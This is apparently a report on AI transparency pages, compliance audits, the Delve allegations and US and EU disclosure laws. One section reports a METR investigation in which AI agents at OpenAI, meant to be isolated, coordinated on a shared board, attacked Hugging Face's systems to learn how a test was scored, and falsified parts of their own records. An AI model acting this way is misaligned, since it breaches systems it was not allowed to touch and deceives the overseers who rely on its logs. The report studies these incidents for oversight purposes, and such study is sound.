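The most common weakness is probably scope, since an auditor can be right about everything she examined and still miss a risk outside it. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that cover a developer's flagship product but miss an internal version with fewer safeguards, and tests on a system whose settings differ from those customers get. The email company could have the same problem if its SOC 2 report covered its older mail software but not the new assistant. Its trust centre would show the same badge whether or not the report covered the assistant, so separate certification entries for a product and its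 AI feature, like Esri's, are useful.

Audits can also fail because of how auditors are paid. Auditors approved the accounts of the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard before both collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues trace such failures to auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Forbidding a company to pay more for a favourable result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below that because there are so few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't go through the company being audited.

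Independence also conflicts with expertise, because many of the people who understand advanced models well enough to audit them have worked for the developers and still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit but let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. This is a sensible compromise for a small field, though it won't do much to reassure a reader who distrusts the developer.

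Customers may also expect too much of an audit. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public assumes that a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise something more modest. Likewise, auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company determined to hide something has a good chance of succeeding.

### The Delve allegations

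Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies get through security audits. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

The whistleblower, DeepDelver, also alleged in *Delve* that the start-up hosted trust pages for its customers listing security measures the customers had never implemented. If this is true, a buyer who compared such a page with the audit report behind it would have found that they agreed, because both came through the same company.

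WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo. Honest SOC 2 reports also contain a lot of standard wording, so this is less damning than it sounds. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain.

According to the same article, Delve's chief executive replied that the source of the documents was a hacker, not a whistleblower. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether anyone had tested the controls. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, cut its ties with the company, and a class action followed. Neither event proves the allegations. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver had not independently verified them but considered them specific enough to take seriously.

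The incentives are worrying, whatever turns out to be true about Delve. Compliance Hub Wiki, not a strong source, repeats a report that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included an ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test. It also notes that the company buying a report often isn't the one that suffers if the report is wrong. A start-up wants the document because a customer's purchasing department has asked for it, so the cheapest and fastest version will do. The purchasing department sees a SOC 2 report and marks the requirement as met. A fee of $6,000 can't pay for many days of an auditor's time, but neither side has much reason to ask how many the auditor spent.

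IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability. If the email company had bought such a report in good faith, it might still have to explain to its customers why controls it had called audited did not exist. A customer can reduce this risk by looking up the audit firm, reading the section on tests, and asking for an example of an exception. A report that lists no exceptions for a complicated system may be genuine, but it is worth checking more closely.

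### Three researchers inside OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn from private evidence. After OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

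OpenAI gave the auditors about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The auditors learned that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automated scoring worked. Hugging Face could have recorded the intrusion on its own servers, but not the agents' reasoning.

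The researchers also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, the result is uncomfortable for auditors, who normally check everything else against a system's logs.

More access led to better conclusions. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and provided a much larger set. To check whether that set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They discovered only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's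 name.

OpenAI still had considerable control over the audit. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned repairs would be effective, so customers can't learn from METR's report whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The researchers could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model involved. Many transcripts were too long to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them, and the agents made mistakes. The model behind those agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident.

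METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions, which is much more useful than silence about redactions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

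Arrangements like this one happen only by invitation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

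### Who requires or promises audits

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later. Cooley (2026), another law firm, gives 2028 as the effective date, probably because the main duties begin then. The audit rule applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Earlier laws in California and New York require such companies to publish safety information but not to have it audited.

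The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, addresses several of the weaknesses described above. The developer may choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the methods and name everyone involved. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors will see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so the public will get more than it does from SOC 2.

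However, the auditor examines only whether the developer follows the law's rules on catastrophic risk, which the text defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Keeping office emails for too long falls far below that threshold, and the email company would not be covered anyway unless it trained such models itself.

There may also be too few auditors. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued that no credible independent audit ecosystem exists yet. CCIA's members have an interest in delay, but Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, also list the shortage of auditors among the most urgent problems.

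Two California laws seem designed to improve the supply of auditors, whereas Illinois creates a demand for them. California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. CIO Dive explains that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework. A register that covered security auditors could have helped Delve's customers by letting them look up the auditors who had signed their reports.

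At the federal level, AI companies have only made promises. On 29 September, leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC report, quotes the accord's request that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the words "or evaluator", a company could arguably comply by letting an outsider test one model for a week. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the accord is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

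Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the White House accord calls for. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because it doesn't give them that level of access. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling the accord, which is a lower standard.

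OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October. According to the CNBC report, two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and disputed the account one of the two men gave of a climate of fear. Outsiders can't settle who is right. But evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk, and employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they say.

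Anthropic has published more about its terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. Like Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Depending on how the work goes, this arrangement could come close to AAL-2.

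Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, a choice that is open to criticism. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it may hardly depend on Anthropic's fees, but Tom's Guide reports that the two already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

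Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives further details of METR's access. Six METR employees will take part, and Anthropic can't forbid them to publish, although it can ask them to redact information in a few predefined categories. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except legal material, details of the models' architecture and users' data. The last exception protects users' privacy, but it also means METR could not inspect stored conversations to check whether Anthropic had deleted old ones on time.

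## When a published description becomes legally binding

The company behind the example page chose to publish it and could take it down at any time. While the page is up, however, a false claim on it can break the law just as a false advertisement can. A claim can also become a term of a contract. If a large customer's lawyers attach the page to the agreement, keeping prompts for 40 days puts the company in breach. Standard software contracts often exclude everything outside the signed document, so a customer who relies on claim 4 should get it written into the contract.

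### The American test for deception

In the US, the main law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the states have similar laws of their own. In a letter to Congress that still serves as the standard account of the test, the FTC (1983) listed three elements:

- A company makes a statement, omits something or does something that is likely to mislead.
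- It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

Suppose that support engineers at the email company can open stored conversations, contrary to claim 7. The claim is express, so the FTC would not need a survey to establish what it means. A reasonable administrator would take "cannot read" to describe a technical barrier, not a staff policy. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies don't advertise things buyers don't care about. None of the three elements concerns what the company knew or intended. Claim 7 would therefore be deceptive even if the company's managers sincerely believed it, as would many of the honest mistakes that researchers found in app privacy labels.

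The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of the people it is aimed at, so a company can assume more knowledge when writing for IT specialists than for the general public. If reasonable readers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Small print may not correct a false headline, so it would be risky to announce "staff cannot read conversations" in large type and mention the exception for abuse reviews only in a footnote.

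The FTC also said it is reluctant to bring a case when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because sellers who need customers to come back have little reason to lie. Claims about an AI product's data handling are much harder to judge, since a customer can use an email assistant for years without finding out how long the company keeps prompts.

### Zoom's encryption and Pieces' error rate

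The FTC's 2020 case against Zoom is the closest precedent for claim 7. Since at least 2016, Zoom had claimed to protect meetings with end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) notes that Zoom made the claim in its blog posts, app, website and other documentation, and repeated it to customers who asked about security. According to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), Zoom's servers held keys that could have given the company access to meetings. This count depended on what Zoom was able to do, so the FTC did not need to show that any employee had listened in.

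Two other counts resemble problems with AI products. Zoom had told customers that it would store recordings in its secure cloud once a meeting ended, but it first kept them unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. In July 2018, it also released a Mac update, described as fixing minor bugs, that installed a hidden web server on 3.8 million users' computers. The server bypassed a safeguard in Apple's Safari browser and remained on the computer after users deleted Zoom. The FTC alleged that leaving this out of the description was deceptive, so a company can be liable for an uninformative changelog as well as for a false claim.

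The crucial evidence came from Zoom's chief product officer, who, according to JD Supra's *FTC Announces Settlement with Zoom*, revealed in an April 2020 blog post that end-to-end encryption was generally unavailable for Zoom meetings. By then Zoom had publicly claimed to offer it for almost four years. The FTC notes that Zoom's user base had grown from 10 million to 300 million since December 2019, mostly because of the pandemic, so many people had joined while Zoom was still making the claim.

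Zoom settled under an order that bars it from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices and requires a security programme, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Zoom must give the assessor all material facts, and a senior manager must certify compliance every year. The order did not require Zoom to pay anything, and two of the five commissioners voted against it. One dissenter, Rohit Chopra, argued that deception had probably helped Zoom win its market from honest competitors and that the settlement did nothing for the small businesses that had relied on its claims. The majority replied that getting more would have taken long litigation with doubtful prospects, since many people used Zoom for free or paid by the month, and that the order would allow significant penalties if Zoom broke it.

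The majority's order protected users quickly, but Chopra was right about the incentive. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. Once a company breaks an existing order, the FTC can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Private lawsuits can cost more. Zoom later agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action, although that case also covered strangers intruding on meetings.

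Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies concerned advertised error rates. Pieces sells hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' records. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the company's website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The Texas Attorney General found that the figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were giving Pieces their patients' data.

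A rate this low is very hard to support. By the 3/*n* rule, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. At five minutes per summary, checking them would take a clinician 25,000 hours.

National Law Review's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation but that Pieces paid none. Under the settlement, the company must, for five years, avoid unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and tell customers about known risks and the type of data used to train its model. National Law Review says any figures Pieces publishes must match an independent auditor's findings, but Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the company can explain what the figures mean instead of having them audited. If Kelley Drye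 is right, Pieces could publish figures that nobody outside the company had checked, as long as it explained them well.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its error rate accurately. The two sides settled, so no court decided who was right, and hospitals still don't know how often the product makes a severe error.

The FTC settled two similar AI cases in 2025. Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent tests on general text had found 53% accuracy, not much better than guessing. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support but paid no fine. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. In both cases, an outsider could test the product, by giving the detector some text or by examining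 a customer's website. Nobody can test claims 4 or 7 that way, so a company takes much less risk if it gets them wrong.

### Why companies prefer vague claims

The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, and it rarely pursues honestly held opinions. A vague statement such as "we take your privacy seriously" can hardly be false. Because "we keep prompts for 30 days" becomes false if the company still has them on day 31, a cautious lawyer may suggest "we keep prompts only as long as necessary", which gives the customer nothing to check and the FTC very little to prosecute. A company that uses bland language throughout is fairly safe, but the FTC once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in an advertisement for a television antenna because it lent weight to the seller's other inflated claims.

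A detailed disclosure can also provide evidence for a different lawsuit. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examine California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. A developer that names the copyrighted books it used gives their publishers evidence for a copyright suit. Leaving the books out breaks AB 2013, but the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation under California's general unfair competition law. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

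Lawmakers also made AB 2013 vaguer before passing it. After industry objections, they reduced the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary". The document OpenAI published under the law mentions publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, a list that would fit almost any developer. Google covers all its generative AI services in one document and acknowledges that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three. xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

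Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. When American law began to treat sesame as a major allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because producers run little risk by declaring an allergen. The equivalent on a transparency page is a sentence like "we may share data with service providers in any country". It remains true whatever the company does, so customers can't tell from it whether any data leaves the EU.

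### California and New York

Deception law applies to what a company chooses to publish, but a few newer laws also require publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, as well as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

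Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it, which makes a company's own safety policy legally binding. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework also sets out how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so SB 53 does little to prevent silent updates.

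The ban on false statements is narrower than Section 5. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and, for large developers, about whether they follow their framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law's full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA archive of AI laws, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, although the ban also covers smaller frontier developers. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

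In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous wording makes a violation harder to prove, and SB 53 doesn't set much of a standard for clarity.

The public sees only part of what developers report under SB 53. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the office will publish annual figures on incidents without identifying the companies involved. Developers may also redact their public documents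 to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the type of redaction and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act close to SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it now uses the same $500 million threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same seven items for the transparency report and a similar ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The act adds a rule that a large developer may not operate in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education RAISE Act enters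 into force* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the amendments became law, expected false statements to carry maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It names New York's attorney general as the enforcer, while Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* names a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both may be partly right, since the office can supervise developers while the attorney general takes them to court. Mondaq also warns that a federal executive order creates several ways to challenge state AI laws, so the act may not survive in its present form.

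The two acts, like the Illinois audit law, do not cover the email company or a false claim about keeping prompts for 30 days, so customers would have to rely on the older laws against deception.

### The EU's documentation duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes more carefully between audiences. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose AI models have had three main documentation duties:

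- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following an official template.
- They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- They must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and provide it on request to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities.

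Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the last two duties. Under the second duty, the email company could ask the developer of model X for the information, but its customers have no right to see it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers a way to meet these duties. Its Model Documentation Form is a template for facts about a model, with each entry marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. One entry is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash of its files, which could support claim 1. Signatories must keep the form up to date and keep old versions for ten years, so a regulator could reconstruct changes that customers never heard about. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this information. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined,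 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not include the form.

The AI Act requires much less of an ordinary product. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants, have much heavier documentation duties, but an email assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

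The example page has more in common with the notices required by the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In these notices, an organisation tells people why it is collecting their data, who receives it, how long it will be kept and whether it will leave the EU. This covers much of claims 2 and 4. When an employer buys the assistant, the employer usually has to inform its employees, and it has to get the facts from the email company. If the email company gives a false answer, the employer's own notice could be false too.

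| Law | Applies to | What the public gets | What regulators or business customers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Any product or company claim | No duty to publish, but published claims must not deceive | Whatever an investigation demands |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier models | Transparency report; from large developers, also a framework and risk summaries | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
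| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Frontier models | Transparency report; from large developers, also safety protocols | Incident reports and ownership statement |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation for authorities, and separate information for companies building on the model |
| AI Act, chatbots | Products | Notice that users are dealing with AI | Little, unless the product is high-risk |
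| GDPR | Organisations handling personal data | Privacy notice to the people concerned | Records and answers for data protection authorities |

Regulators have had little time to enforce the AI-specific laws. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act had not taken effect. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Most of the settled cases about published claims were therefore brought under deception law. In the four described above, Zoom, Pieces and Workado paid the authorities nothing, and accessiBe paid $1 million.

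### Whether regulators could spot a false disclosure

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in laws on data transparency. Some disclosures are too thin for their stated purpose, some change nobody's behaviour, and some go unchecked. The third gap matters most for liability, because a ban on false statements has little effect if no one can tell which statements are false.

American food labels inspired many proposals for AI disclosure. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These agencies employ many scientists, and a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal. The agencies that would check AI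 disclosures have few AI experts, and they can't determine what a model was trained on by examining the finished model.

This argument concerns training data, and some product claims are easier to check. An investigator with legal powers could demand the email company's deletion logs and have an ordinary database engineer read them. But the regulator first needs a reason to investigate. In Zoom's case, the regulator had a public admission, and South Korea's regulator had network traffic that anyone with the right equipment could record. If claim 7 were false, there would be no such evidence outside the company.

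Competitors have the expertise and motive to look for false claims, and American law lets them sue over false advertising. In 2014, the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink. Shen and colleagues cite the case as a success, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. A rival email company might also hesitate to sue over claims like its own.

Employees know more than regulators or competitors. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report violations to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer at the email company who knew that claim 7 was false would instead have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

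### What would deter a false claim

Suppose a company cares only about money and is deciding whether to publish a claim it knows to be false. Let *G* be the profit it expects from the claim, *p* the chance that it is caught and penalised, and *F* the penalty. The false claim doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

With a 5% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $50,000. If claim 7 brings in contracts worth $200,000 in profit, a company like this will publish it. To deter the company, the authorities would have to raise the chance of detection above 20% or the penalty above $4 million.

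| Chance of being caught and penalised | Expected cost with a $1 million penalty | Expected cost with a $10 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $5 million |

The last column uses the maximum that California lawmakers originally proposed for SB 53. The lower cap they adopted is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it is unlikely to deter one that has a lot to gain. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, and even a 5% chance of paying it would cost €30 million on average, but actual fines are often far below the maximum.

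Lost customers and private lawsuits add to *F*, and for a company that relies on its customers' trust they may cost more than any fine. Like fines, they depend on someone discovering the truth, so better verification raises the expected cost of all three.

The chance *p* is the product of three probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone outside the company discovers the false claim, a 20% chance that a regulator then takes up the case, and a 50% chance that the case succeeds. Then *p* is 5%. Perfect verification would make discovery certain, but *p* would reach only 10% and the expected cost $100,000, still too little to protect customers from a claim worth $200,000. If the better evidence also made regulators twice as likely to act and nearly certain to win, *p* would rise to about 40%. Technical proof and audits are therefore most useful where the evidence reaches someone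 who can act on it. A SOC 2 report that customers may read only in confidence deters false claims less than a public attestation log does.

The chance of detection also varies greatly among the seven claims. A company that lies about the sending permission in claim 5 should expect an administrator to notice quickly. For claim 7, the chance may be close to zero unless an employee talks or the company has agreed to some kind of technical proof. If the chance of detection is 0.5%, even a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of only $50,000.

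Strict enforcement can also discourage honest companies from publishing specific claims. Suppose the email company believes claim 4 but sees a 10% chance that some forgotten log makes it false. If regulators would catch and penalise half of all false claims, with a penalty of $1 million, publishing it has an expected cost of $50,000 (10% × 50% × $1 million). If the claim brings in only $30,000, the company will delete it or replace "30 days" with "as long as necessary". SB 53's good-faith exception would remove most of this cost, but it also gives careless developers a defence, and the attorney general would have to show that the developer's belief was insincere or unreasonable.

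Better verification can help an honest company too. If it searches its systems for forgotten logs before publishing and cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 1%, its expected cost drops to $5,000, and it can afford to keep the precise claim. A dishonest company gains nothing from the same search because it already knows its claim is false.

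## Whether publication changes what companies do

A company faces no consequences for a false claim on its transparency page until somebody acts on it. Someone has to read the claim, notice that it is false or that something is missing, find evidence that would convince others, and have enough power to make the company respond.

If claim 5 is false and the email company's assistant has permission to send mail, an administrator who compares the page with the list of permissions will notice the contradiction and can prove it with a screenshot. She can also switch the assistant off for the whole organisation, so one person can complete every step. If claim 7 is false and staff can read conversations, the process usually stops at the second step, because customers see nothing that would make them doubt the claim. Claims about the model can also be hard to disprove, because some providers' terms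 restrict benchmarking.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a longer "action cycle", in which the organisation that disclosed the information must also notice how people react, understand why, and decide to change. The organisation can misread the reaction. A cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when the real cause is that shoppers have started to avoid sugar. Similarly, if customers leave the email assistant off because of the 30-day retention period, but the sales staff record the reason as price, the company will leave the period unchanged.

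Fung and colleagues also distinguish between disclosure that has effects and disclosure that is effective. If shoppers use nutrition labels to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what they buy without reducing heart disease, one of the law's purposes. The email company might likewise respond to complaints about claim 4 by replacing "30 days" with "as long as necessary". The complaints would have changed the claim but left customers worse informed.

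### The case for publishing

A few capable readers, such as a journalist, a researcher or a large customer's security team, may be enough for publication to influence a company, even if most customers never read the page. Suppose 5,000 organisations use the assistant, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of noticing that claim 5 is false. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one organisation notices is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The others benefit if that one speaks up. This works only if customers have some chance of noticing. For claim 7 they have none, so having more customers doesn't help.

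Publication also gives these readers a specific claim to check against the evidence. If Zoom had never mentioned end-to-end encryption, its servers would have held the same encryption keys, but the FTC would have had a much weaker case for deception.

Disclosure can change a company's behaviour before anyone reads it, which may be the most underrated benefit of publishing. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) report in *Targeting Transparency* that some American chemical companies reduced their toxic pollution after they were required to disclose it, but before the public and the press had responded. The email company might discover its forgotten error-tracking service only because someone had to check claim 4 before the page went online.

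Unlike the chemical companies, which had to publish their figures, the email company can drop a claim that proves embarrassing. Even compulsory figures can mislead. Fung and colleagues note that some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted, possibly more toxic chemicals, and that others reduced their reported pollution only by changing how they estimated it.

### The case against

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford question the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency. One is that it can be disconnected from power, so that people learn about a problem, see nothing happen and become cynical. Another is that an organisation can hide important facts by publishing a mass of unimportant ones.

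An employee whose company has bought the email assistant can read that the provider keeps her prompts for 30 days, but her employer chose the product and she may not be able to refuse it. Similarly, Fung and colleagues found that the labels employers are legally required to put on hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from and little say over their working conditions.

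In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) criticise laws that require lenders, doctors, online shops and many others to give people standard information before a decision. They argue that such laws misunderstand how people make decisions and can succeed only through "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and readers. They also believe that disclosure rules drive out better regulation. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

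Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Business buyers are probably more careful, but a transparency page is one more document for them to read, alongside the privacy policy, the contract and the audit report.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach because they ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* adds that disclosures with different aims need different tests of success. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves object only to standard information that a lawmaker has selected to help individuals choose, and do not claim that information never helps anyone.

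Their argument therefore does little to weaken the case for relying on a few expert readers. A page that 999 out of 1,000 customers ignore could still be useful if the remaining one can check it and has some power over the company. Ananny and Crawford's objection is harder to answer, because even an expert reader may lack that power.

### What restaurant hygiene grades showed

For years, the favourite example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade card in Los Angeles restaurant windows. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county's governing board voted for a new rule a month later, and from January 1998 inspectors issued a hygiene grade after every inspection. Restaurants had to display the card if their city had adopted the rule.

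Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a study published in 2003, compared inspection results, sales tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the change. They reported three main effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Before the cards, revenue had not responded to hygiene scores.
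- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

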